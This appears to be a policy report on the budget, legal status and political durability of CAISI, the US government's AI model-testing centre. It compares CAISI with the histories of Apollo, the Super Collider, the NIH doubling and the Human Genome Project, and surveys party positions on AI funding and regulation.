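Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the events of April to June and attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Bennet (2026) reports the July change in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

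The halt in publication also undermines the case for CAISI's budget. NIST promised eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 in return for more money, so CAISI would miss the target if it did all eight evaluations without publishing the results. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

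That story also cites two anonymous former officials as saying that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, describes a more formal plan in which three senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier.

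Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Supporters think the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money, by working more closely with the president's advisers. They have a point about influence, because Transformer reports that CAISI was only marginally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI staff appear to have tested the technology just days earlier. But closer contact would not make CAISI's findings more credible to outsiders, who can no longer read them.

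CAISI has had a little more to spend than its appropriation. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. The loan helps explain why two comparisons with Britain's AI Security Institute differ. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

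A loan is a poor way to fund permanent staff, because the money runs out and agencies normally have to repay at least part of it. When the loan ends, CAISI will need another $5 million a year to avoid shrinking.

### From $10 million to $100 million

In June 2026 the House Science Committee considered a bill to establish CAISI by law under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor was Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also sponsored the NAIRR bill. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft from just before the committee's vote, would authorise $20 million a year. Four different sums were therefore under discussion:

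| Sum ($ million a year) | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Appropriation for 2026 | Upper limit in the statement accompanying the January law |
| 27 | Administration's request for 2027 | Sent to Congress in April |
| 20 | Authorisation for 2027–2032 | Approved by the House committee on 25 June |
| 100 | Higher authorisation in Obernolte's amendment | Withdrawn on 25 June |

The bill to strengthen CAISI would authorise less money for the centre than the administration requested. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". According to Roll Call, he offered the $100 million amendment but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. The committee chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but warned against endangering the bill's later progress.

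A House procedural rule explains their caution. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that the rule prevents a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. CAISI's ceiling was $20 million. Transformer's sources say the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which conflicts with Roll Call's account of the meeting. In both accounts, the committee left CAISI's funding in the bill at $20 million.

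Appropriators already decide how much CAISI receives each year, and the ceiling also lets them limit what another committee can propose for later years. Raising the authorisation to $100 million would have given supporters a larger figure to cite in the yearly negotiations, but, as NSF's experience shows, it would not have produced $100 million.

A low authorisation could also become an obstacle, because House rules let a member object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorised amount. An opponent could use a $20 million authorisation to challenge a $27 million appropriation. The House routinely waives this rule for spending bills, so the objection would probably fail.

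CAISI's budget for 2027 remains unsettled. The Senate committee's summary lists AI among the fields its $1.1 billion for NIST would support, but gives no separate figure for CAISI. The Senate text was still a committee draft when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released it on 12 November. Until Congress finishes the 2027 bills, CAISI has to operate at roughly its 2026 level.

### When the money comes late

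Even a popular spending law can arrive too late to be fully useful. Fiscal year 2026 began with a 43-day government shutdown, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. Agencies then ran on stopgap funding until President Trump signed the science spending law on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year. In June, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending the money. NIST can carry some money into later years, so the delay postpones much of its work instead of cancelling it. But a centre that tests new models can't easily make up for evaluations it missed as those models came onto the market.

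Fiscal 2027 has followed a similar path. Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reports that the House cleared the current stopgap on 1 September. On 1 December, ten days before the stopgap was due to expire, the parties had not agreed on what would follow it, according to IBTimes UK.

Another stopgap looked likely. Trapnell quotes Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, who had heard people discuss only an extension into February or March. Tom Cole, the House committee's chairman, still hoped to pass as many full-year bills as possible, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Patty Murray, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, wanted a stopgap for every agency so that her party could negotiate the full-year bills after taking control of Congress in January.

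The main obstacles were disputes largely unrelated to science. Some Democrats wanted to attach limits on funding for the war in Iran, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* describes a dispute among Republicans over hemp products. The two parties were also hundreds of billions of dollars apart on total spending. The House and Senate committees were closer on the science bill. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* totals $77.3 billion, compared with $81.1 billion in the Senate draft. NSF accounts for almost half the difference.

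If the next stopgap lasts until 31 March and Congress then gives CAISI the full $27 million, CAISI would have spent about $5 million in the first half of the year and have $22 million left for the second. To use it all by 30 September, it would have to spend more than four times as fast while recruiting for 34 new posts. If Congress instead extends the stopgap for the whole year, as it did in 2025, CAISI would stay at about $10 million for a fourth year.

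### Withholding money after it becomes law

Impoundment is the executive's delay or refusal to spend money that Congress appropriated. After Richard Nixon did this on a large scale, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The act lets a president ask Congress to cancel an appropriation (a rescission request) and hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. If Congress doesn't agree, the president must release the money. The act also allows some temporary delays, for example to save money through greater efficiency, but it doesn't allow a president to delay spending because he or she dislikes a programme.

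Cancelling money through a rescission bill is easier than appropriating it, because under the 1974 act the bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. In July 2025 Republicans cancelled about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting this way. The minority party therefore has less reason to compromise on a spending law, since the majority can later cancel the parts it dislikes. From January 2027 a Democratic majority could refuse rescission requests.

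A president may be able to cancel funding without Congress's agreement by making the request late in the fiscal year. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it, and the money can expire during that time. In late August 2025 the administration used this tactic, called a pocket rescission, on $4.9 billion in foreign aid that was due to expire on 30 September. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, considers the tactic illegal. In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion while a lawsuit by aid groups continued, on the preliminary view that the act prevented the groups from suing. The Court did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful.

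Russell Vought, the director of OMB, goes further and argues that the 1974 act is unconstitutional. In his view, an appropriation is an upper limit on spending, and presidents since Thomas Jefferson have declined to spend money they thought unnecessary. Opponents reply that the Constitution gives Congress control over spending and requires the president to carry out its laws. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Nixon administration could not release less money for sewage works than the law required. The Court later struck down a 1996 law that let presidents cancel individual spending items.

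Neither decision directly settled Vought's claim, but his opponents have the stronger argument. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but a president with a general power to withhold money could defeat a spending law even after such a vote. Jefferson's best-known example was also much milder. He postponed buying gunboats because the danger had passed, and he told Congress so.

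Enforcement is weak even if the act is valid. GAO can sue to release withheld money, but it has done so only once, in 1975, and dropped the case after the government released the funds. GAO's leadership therefore matters, and Steptoe lists GAO appointments among the issues complicating the November budget talks.

Science agencies have experienced several kinds of withholding and delay:

- The National Institutes of Health held back research grants in 2025, and GAO concluded that August that it had broken the 1974 act. It spent most of the money before the year ended, partly by paying for several years of a project at once, which meant fewer new projects.
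- NSF cancelled more than 1,500 existing grants from April 2025. A judge ordered it to restore many of those at the University of California.
- NIST obligated only about three quarters of its AI money in 2025.

These are legally different. Cancelling a grant isn't impoundment if the agency awards the money to someone else in time, although the first team still loses its project. Ordinary delays in hiring or contracting can also leave money unspent, so NIST's figures don't prove that anyone withheld it deliberately. NIST and NSF have some protection from pocket rescissions because much of their research money stays available for more than one year.

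CAISI's budget has a different weakness, because it is set at "up to" $10 million, with no minimum. That is less than 1% of the $1,249.2 million account that pays for NIST's laboratories. NIST could spend the whole account while giving CAISI almost nothing, and the 1974 act would probably not apply, because NIST would have spent what Congress appropriated.

### What a statute would prevent

Obernolte's bill would make it harder to abolish CAISI. At present, a commerce secretary can rename the centre, change its duties or close it without asking Congress. The bill, H.R. 9363, would require the centre to exist and list its duties, including tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Transformer argues that this stability could also attract better staff. But most of CAISI's recent problems could still have happened under the bill:

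| Problem | Would H.R. 9363 prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An administration closes the centre or gives it different duties | Yes, until the law expires |
| The appropriation stays at $10 million | No, Congress would still decide the sum each year |
| The White House forces out a director | No, the bill sets no fixed term |
| The administration stops publication | No, publishing evaluations would be optional |
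| Staff report informally to the White House | No, and the director could send advice directly to White House bodies |
| A stopgap delays expansion | No |
| NIST spends less on CAISI than Congress intended | Only indirectly, through a yearly budget report to Congress |

The bill would also write some of CAISI's present limits into law. The centre would have no power to regulate, and companies' participation in its tests would remain voluntary. It could publish a developer's information only with the developer's consent, which might encourage companies to share sensitive details but would let them keep embarrassing ones secret. The bill would help with recruitment by letting the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the ordinary pay rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's. It would expire five years after enactment, although it authorises money for six fiscal years.

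Even a body with permanent legal status can stop functioning. The law that created NSF requires it to have a National Science Board, which approves major awards and oversees the agency. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all the board's 22 members, and in early July every seat was still empty. Congress couldn't force the president to fill the seats promptly.

More specific wording could prevent some of these failures. Congress could require CAISI to publish each evaluation within 90 days, with exceptions for classified or dangerous details. A fixed term would make it harder to remove a director, though courts have become less willing to let Congress protect officials from dismissal. Congress could also require, in the appropriations act itself, that NIST spend at least $27 million on CAISI. NIST could no longer use that money for other work, and GAO would have a clear basis for a lawsuit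 if OMB withheld it. A later Congress could still choose a smaller sum.

H.R. 9363 will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it, and a new committee could change the $20 million figure, the provision making publication optional, or both.

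## What makes agreement on a research budget last

H.R. 9363 has the approval of one House committee. A research programme needs much wider agreement to keep its money for a decade. It may need the support of both parties, both chambers of Congress and the president, and that support has to survive a change in who holds power. Congress and the president don't always agree on research spending, and neither do the two chambers. The 2026 science spending law passed with large majorities from both parties in both chambers, although the administration had asked for far less. In 1993 the president and the Senate wanted to finish the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, but the House ended it with votes from both parties.

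Legislators can also share a goal without agreeing on a sum. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized much larger budgets for the National Science Foundation (NSF), but later Congresses declined to fund them. Congress and two presidents did agree to double the 1998 budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) within five years, but they did not agree on its funding after that.

People often support the same budget for different reasons. Suppose 66 senators back a programme to test frontier models. Thirty of them worry about a foreign rival, 20 expect jobs in their states and 16 fear an accident. If relations with the rival improve and half of the first group lose interest, 51 supporters remain, fewer than the 60 needed to end debate. The programme could lose its funding even though the other 36 senators haven't changed their minds and the tests are as useful as before.

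### Vetoes, attention and beneficiaries

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) calls anyone who can block a change a veto player, such as the US president, a chamber of Congress or a party in a coalition government. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy is more stable when there are more veto players or their views are further apart.

A research budget depends heavily on the fallback, the amount a programme gets if nobody agrees. Suppose a programme received $70 million last year, the Senate wants to give it $80 million, and the president wants to give it $100 million. Each will accept any sum that is closer to its preferred amount than the fallback is.

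| House's preferred sum | If no bill passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | Last year's sum continues | $70 million |
| $20 million | Last year's sum continues | $70 million |
| $20 million | The money stops | Less than $40 million |

A hostile new House can't cut the budget if last year's sum continues automatically, but it can force a cut of more than $30 million if funding lapses. American appropriations fall between these cases because they expire, but a stopgap usually follows. Tsebelis's theory therefore predicts that a new programme will be hard to start and an existing one will be safe only while Congress keeps extending its funding.

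Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start from the limits of politicians' attention. Legislators can examine only a few budgets closely each year, so most budgets change little. Pressure for a larger change builds up until a crisis or a new idea puts the subject at the top of the agenda. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. *A general empirical law of public budgets* finds it in many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential, and at several levels of government. The size of yearly changes roughly follows a power function:

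chance of a change larger than x = c × x^(−a)

The constants c and a differ between governments. If a is 2, for example, and a budget changes by more than 10% in one year out of five, it would change by more than 40% in one year out of 80. If the changes followed a bell curve instead, one that large would happen about once in three million years.

Researchers still argue about how to measure the pattern. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a dispute over L-kurtosis, a statistic many researchers use to detect unusually frequent extreme changes. Epp and Baumgartner, in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, removed several quirks of the American data that could have produced the pattern by accident, and the pattern's overall shape hardly changed. The theory predicts long calm periods for a research budget and occasional large jumps or cuts, but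 it can't predict when those changes will come.

In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups and so change the politics of the issue. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, points out that Patashnik chose reforms that help the general public and have no powerful group behind them. Safety research has the same difficulty, because its benefits go to almost everyone in small amounts.

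Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, advise policymakers to ask in advance whether a policy will build support for itself or undermine it. Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, clearly built support. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident its beneficiaries would mobilise to defend it. On this account, a research budget should last if it creates laboratories, careers and users of the results, because the people involved would all notice its loss.

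### Apollo

In May 1961, President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing, a few weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit. The yearly sums below come from *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*.

| Fiscal year | Apollo ($ million) | Votes on NASA's budget for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 160 | – |
| 1963 | 617 | House authorises it 343–0; Senate rejects a cut 66–4 |
| 1964 | 2,229 | – |
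| 1965 | 2,615 | Senate rejects a 10% cut to Apollo 42–38 |
| 1966 | 2,967 | House authorises it 389–11 |
| 1967 | 2,916 | – |
| 1968 | 2,556 | – |
| 1969 | 2,025 | House authorises it 262–105 |

The unanimous House vote, described in NASA's *Progress in Washington*, took place when Apollo was still cheap. In fiscal year 1963 the program took only about a sixth of the agency's budget, according to NASA's *Chariots for Apollo*. That August the Senate overwhelmingly rejected an attempt to give NASA less than the president wanted (Voteview, *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 362*). Two years later Apollo cost four times as much, and a proposal to cut it by a tenth failed by only four votes (Voteview, *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 414*). Most senators probably still wanted to reach the Moon, but many now objected to the price.

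By June 1969, a month before the first Moon landing, yearly spending on Apollo was almost a third below its 1966 peak. Much of the fall was planned, because engineers needed less money once they had designed and tested the Saturn V rocket. Lower spending on the rocket and its engines accounted for about $780 million of the $940 million drop.

But Congress was also unwilling to pay for what came next. A White House paper in the Richard Nixon Presidential Library reports that Congress cut NASA's 1968 request by about 10%, taking the money from proposed new programmes. One of them, Apollo Applications, would have used the Moon programme's equipment for other missions. By then, the Vietnam War was competing for the same money. The paper also gives the House votes of 389–11 and 262–105.

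Apollo's spending nearly quadrupled in 1963 and more than tripled the next year, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's account well. Its decline is harder to explain with Patashnik's account. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak, many of them at contractors with influential friends in Congress, yet they couldn't win a successor program of the same size.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

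The Super Collider was meant to smash protons together in a 54-mile circular tunnel in Texas. Its estimated cost rose from a little over $4 billion to $5.9 billion in 1989 and nearly $11 billion in 1993, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). In 1989 a senior Energy Department official had promised to build it for $5.9 billion or not at all.

The House voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in June 1993. In September the Senate voted 57 to 42 to keep it, with ten more senators against it than the year before (AIP's *Back from the Precipice* (1993)). Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to fund it in full. On 19 October the House rejected that agreement by 282 votes to 143, against President Clinton's wishes (Los Angeles Times' *House Calls Halt to Super Collider* (1993)). AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists 85 Democrats among the 143 supporters,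 so only about a third of each party wanted to continue.

The Senate gave way and voted 89–11 for the bill to end the Super Collider, which redirected $640 million from construction to closing out contracts (Los Angeles Times, *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*). The government had already spent about $2 billion, and crews had built 11 miles of tunnel (Los Angeles Times, *Terminating the Super Collider*).

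The collider, in the last row of the veto table, needed new money every year. Each veto player had to approve that money, so having more of them made the collider less secure, and one chamber's refusal was enough to end it. The senators who wanted to save it would have had to hold up the entire energy and water bill, including projects in their own states.

AIP blames the collider's defeat partly on the budget deficit, poor accounting and the lack of foreign contributions. Newly elected members also mattered, since 81 of the 113 who voted opposed the collider, many after campaigning to cut spending. AIP wrote this days after the vote and called it an initial appraisal, so it is hard to say which cause mattered most. Few opponents attacked the science. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican who helped lead the effort to end the project, called it good science that the country couldn't afford.

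### Doubling the NIH budget

By contrast, NIH's budget grew by at least 14% a year for five years, through a change of president and party. *Appropriations for the National Institutes of Health, Fiscal Year 2003*, published by NIH, shows that President Bush's request for the final year would by itself have completed the doubling that began under President Clinton.

These figures come from Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). The last column adjusts for the cost of biomedical research.

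| Fiscal year | Budget ($ billion) | Change from the year before | Purchasing power compared with 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 13.7 | +7.3% | −40% |
| 1999 | 15.6 | +14.3% | −34% |
| 2000 | 17.8 | +14.1% | −27% |
| 2001 | 20.5 | +14.7% | −19% |
| 2002 | 23.3 | +14.0% | −11% |
| 2003 | 27.2 | +16.5% | – |
| 2004 | 28.0 | +3.2% | −1% |
| 2006 | 28.6 | −0.1% | −7% |
| 2013 | 29.3 | −5.0% | −22% |
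| 2015 | 30.3 | +0.6% | −22% |
| 2023 | 47.7 | +5.5% | −2% |
| 2026 | 47.5 | +1.0% | −10% |

The growth stopped as soon as Congress reached its target. Researchers had already responded to the larger budget by applying for more grants. During the doubling, 30–32% of applications succeeded. The rate fell to 22% in 2005 and an estimated 19% in 2006, even though the budget was larger in cash terms in both years than in 2003. A scientist who began training in 1999 because money was plentiful would have applied for a first grant at about the worst time.

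The yearly changes look like a punctuated equilibrium. Of the 31 that the Congressional Research Service lists from 1996 to 2026, about half were no larger than 3.2% in either direction, five were 14% or more, and none was between 8.8% and 14%. But the large increases came from a five-year plan, so a single burst of attention doesn't explain them all.

Patashnik's account better explains why NIH has kept its funding since. For 2026 the administration proposed to cut the budget by 40.6% and to merge or abolish most of the 24 institutes and centres that fund research. Congress instead raised the budget by 1% and kept the old structure. Nearly 82% of the budget goes to outside researchers, and it supports more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 hospitals, universities and other institutions. Most members of Congress therefore have someone nearby who would complain about a deep cut. That seems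 to have been enough to protect the budget in cash terms, but inflation still reduced its value for more than a decade after 2003.

### The Human Genome Project

The Energy Department proposed a large project to read the human genome. Many biologists at first opposed it because they saw it as a threat to their own grants. When NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, heard about the plan in 1986, he compared it to the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, offering to build the B-2 bomber.

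Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project* describes how the biologists changed their minds. The National Research Council set up a panel that included prominent sceptics, and the panel spent its early meetings on technical questions instead of budgets. Walter Gilbert, its most forceful supporter of a crash programme, resigned because he was starting a genome company. Agreement became easier without him, and the sceptics accepted a redefined project that put more weight on mapping genes and improving the technology. The panel recommended $200 million a year.

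Politicians had their own reasons to support the Human Genome Project. Senator Pete Domenici wanted work for the Energy Department's laboratories. Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida became interested in biotechnology after a constituent told him it might protect orange groves from frost. Supporters promised new ways to fight disease, a lead in biotechnology, national prestige and a cultural achievement that people would celebrate for centuries. The Senate voted 88–1 for a bill to coordinate the work, but it did not become law. NIH and the Energy Department signed their own agreement to keep Congress from imposing one.

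Even then the chambers disagreed about money. For 1988 the House offered NIH $30 million for genome research and the Senate $6 million. They settled on $18 million, which automatic budget cuts reduced to $17.2 million. After that the combined budget of NIH and the Department of Energy rose every year, from $28 million in 1988 to $87 million in 1990, $243 million in 1996 and $437 million in 2003, according to the department's *Budget*. Having two funders with different motives gave the project some protection against cuts by either one. The department cut its share by 29% in 2003, but an increase at NIH more than made up for it.

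The later growth owes a good deal to the doubling of NIH's total budget. From 1998 to 2003, NIH's genome spending rose by 71%, less than the total did. The project's success also wasn't followed by a collapse in funding like Apollo's. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Funding History* (2008) lists the institute's budget as $490.5 million in 2004, just after the project ended, and $487.9 million planned for 2009. Research costs rose by about 22% over those years, so the institute could buy about 18% less.

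### Which devices protected the money

A research programme can win funding without a founding statute. The genome project won its early budgets under NIH's general powers, and a cabinet secretary created its research centre in 1989 without a new law. A statute matters more when an administration wants to close an agency or change its duties, which CAISI's supporters fear could happen.

Multi-year funding promises work if legislators also deal with the limit on total spending. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 set yearly sums to 2026 for four NIH programmes, including brain and cancer research. Congress appropriated the full $4.8 billion, whereas NSF received far less than the CHIPS and Science Act authorised. The difference is probably because the Cures Act money did not count towards the caps on annual spending, so appropriators didn't have to take it from other programmes.

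The Cures Act also set the cuts in advance. Its total funding fell from $1,085 million in 2023 to $407 million in 2024 and $127 million in 2025, and the part for brain research fell from $450 million to $91 million over the same two years. The full-year stopgap for 2025 would normally have repeated the 2024 amount, but Congress added an exception so that funding followed the Act's lower figure.

Funding that needs no yearly vote is safer still. In work discussed on a Niskanen Center podcast, Stuart Kasdin finds that programmes are more likely to survive if they work through the tax code or pay benefits automatically. A tax credit for safety testing might therefore outlast a grant programme, though companies would choose the tests.

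Spreading the work across many districts helped the space station keep its funding in 1993. Like the collider, the station had rising costs, but AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reports that it survived in the House by one vote in the same week in June that the collider lost 280–150. AIP points out that the station supported far more jobs in more places. However, spreading the work can also raise costs or send it to weaker teams, and a testing centre with a few dozen staff has few jobs to spread.

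A visible rival can release a lot of money quickly, but the support may disappear once the race is won. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in today's money up to its first landing, and expects Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, to cost about $105 billion by the same point. Dreier thinks the United States treated Apollo as a race but was in no hurry with Artemis, at least at first. The genome project had rivals of a different kind. NIH and the Energy Department competed to lead it, and the company Celera Genomics later raced the public project. The two published their draft sequences in the same week of February 2001.

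A clear end point helps legislators judge progress. The Department of Energy and NIH finished the genome project in 13 years, two years ahead of schedule. The Moon landing was an even easier end point to recognise. The NIH doubling aimed only for a sum of money, without specifying what the larger budget should achieve or what it should cost to maintain. Safety research has no obvious end point, because each new generation of models needs new tests. Its supporters could set shorter-term targets, such as a reliable test for one dangerous ability by a given year, but they would have to explain from the start why the work continues afterwards.

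### The case against consensus

A lasting agreement can keep a bad programme going. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* sets out the usual view that countries with more veto players make firmer commitments but adapt more slowly. Slow adaptation could be a problem in AI safety, where a good test may be useless within two years. A ten-year programme designed in 2016 would probably have had little money for language models, and its grant holders would have had good reasons to resist changing it.

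Broad support can also discourage awkward questions. The Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums* describes NIH during the doubling as "uniquely free of critics" and says that legislators "offended no one" by voting for health research. Few of them had reason to ask what would happen in 2004. In 1962 Senator William Proxmire proposed a commission to study whether the Moon programme would draw scientists away from other work. The Senate rejected the proposal 83 to 12. Goolsbee later found that federal research money raised the pay of physicists and aeronautical engineers, which suggests that Proxmire's question was worth investigating.

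Vague aims make agreement easier. A senator can support "American leadership in AI" without deciding whether it means safer models or more powerful ones, and nobody can later prove that the spending failed. Cook-Deegan thought only the genome project's promise about health looked secure, and that the arguments about prestige and cultural value were impossible to settle.

Defenders of consensus can answer that legislators don't have to agree on every project. Congress usually divides NIH's money among its institutes and leaves them to choose most of the research. An institute can stop funding a failed idea without putting its whole budget at risk. This works only if the people choosing projects are willing to drop old ones, which is harder when reviewers have built their careers on the ideas behind those projects.

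A programme can also pay for some of its own criticism. The genome project set aside 3–5% of its money for research on ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether insurers would misuse genetic tests. James Watson, the first head of NIH's genome office, proposed this, and in 1989 Senator Al Gore pressed the Energy Department to do the same. Critics who depend on a programme for their grants may soften their criticism, so inviting sceptics before the plan was settled, as the Research Council did, was probably more valuable.

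Unstable funding also does harm. The United States spent $2 billion on a collider it never used, and the sudden end of NIH's growth hurt young biologists. A safety programme that lost its staff after each election would have to keep rebuilding expertise that takes years to acquire. The better compromise is to commit to an institution and a minimum budget for several years, and let its staff change the list of projects every year.

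## How far American parties, branches and voters agree on AI

Both parties in Congress support government testing of frontier models, and both have voted for public money for AI research. They are more divided over binding rules on developers, which President Trump opposes. The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, but Trump remains president until January 2029. Most new AI laws will therefore need votes from both parties, and any law Trump opposes will need many Republican votes.

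| | Money for safety testing | Money for capability research | Binding rules on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats in Congress | For | For shared research computing, but many are wary of data centres | Mostly for |
| Republicans in Congress | For, in small amounts | For, but divided over how to pay | Divided |
| White House | Wants a larger budget but has stopped publication of results | For, on a very large scale | Against |
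| Large developers | OpenAI has asked for more | Take part in public programmes | Divided |

### Money for testing

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law. It reached agreement partly by postponing the difficult questions. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment. He also withdrew one that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire, because he didn't know the right number either. Roll Call also reports that Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, complained that the Republican majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centres if she offered an amendment about the centres' effects on nearby communities.

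The committee approved several other AI bills that day, most of them unanimously. They covered training, research and voluntary guidelines, and none of the bills Roll Call lists would have required developers to do anything.

The votes for the 2026 science spending law, 397–28 in the House and 82–15 in the Senate, are better evidence because they released money, but they are weak evidence of support for testing. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Passes FY 2026 Commerce, Justice & Science Appropriations Bill* puts the science bill at $78 billion, so CAISI's $10 million was about one dollar in 7,800. The bill was also part of a three-bill package, according to *Van Hollen, Alsobrooks Announce Over $50 Million for Maryland Public Safety*, from Senator Chris Van Hollen's office, so a member could easily have voted for it without having heard of CAISI. The large majorities also came only after negotiation.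 Fedbudgetguy records that the House Appropriations Committee had approved its own version by just 34–28.

The parties gave different reasons for funding NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The Republican summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee said the money would maintain American leadership in AI and quantum technology. Another committee summary, apparently by the Democrats, put carbon dioxide removal first among the fields that would benefit and stressed that the bill rejected a $150 million cut proposed by the administration. Competition with other countries is a risky justification for safety testing, because tests that delay American products seem to make the country less competitive.

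The White House also supports voluntary testing. MeriTalk describes an executive order of 2 June that tells agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that Trump's choice of intelligence and defence officials to lead AI policy makes model safety a national security matter and increases secrecy. Congress and the White House may therefore agree on a budget for CAISI but disagree about who should see its findings.

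The Associated Press reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. In October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 organisations that asked Congress to establish the centre's predecessor by law. The companies deserve some credit for these requests, since a better-funded centre would find more faults in their models. But they give up little by asking, because taxpayers would pay for the tests and the centre couldn't stop a release. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn says the centre's role is unclear if developers are also being encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

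### Money for capability

The House Science Committee's 29–0 vote for NAIRR shows that both parties will support computing power for academics. The parties agree less about the largest sums. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about 1,700 times its request for CAISI. The money is part of a $350 billion defence package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority.

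Republicans have been the main obstacle to Trump's $350 billion military bill. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Republicans offered $60 billion for defence and passed the necessary budget resolution by only two votes. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the elections. On 12 November, Trump urged Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took over.

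House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that deterring threats was "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash", according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). They objected to how the plan would pay for military technology, much of which both committees would fund through the yearly spending bills. From January, no reconciliation package can pass without Democratic votes.

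Opposition to data centres could make a large public building programme harder to defend. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after a campaign in which Husted's votes for data-centre tax breaks were an issue. The president of the League of Conservation Voters said those votes helped Brown win (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*), though an environmental lobbyist has a reason to favour that explanation.

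Some new Democrats go further, including William Lawrence of Michigan, who called for a pause in AI development (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But on 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from data-centre costs. Many senators apparently want the industry to pay for its own power, a much milder demand than a pause.

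### Binding rules

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from that year's reconciliation bill. The vote showed that almost no senator would defend a ban on state rules when no federal rules existed to replace them. It does not prove that both parties want AI regulated, though people often cite it as proof. The House had passed the bill by a single vote in May with a ten-year moratorium in it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had promoted the idea in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Some of the 99 would still accept a ban as part of a federal law they liked.

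The FRONTIER Act's main sponsors, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, now disagree about how far it should override state AI laws. Their original draft would have overridden many of these laws. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revised version would override only the less strict ones, and she may go ahead without Obernolte.

Other proposals for binding rules also have Republican sponsors:

| Proposal | Democrats and allies | Republicans |
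|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original version | Trahan | Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act (House) | Beyer, Jacobs | Maloy |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer | Lawler |
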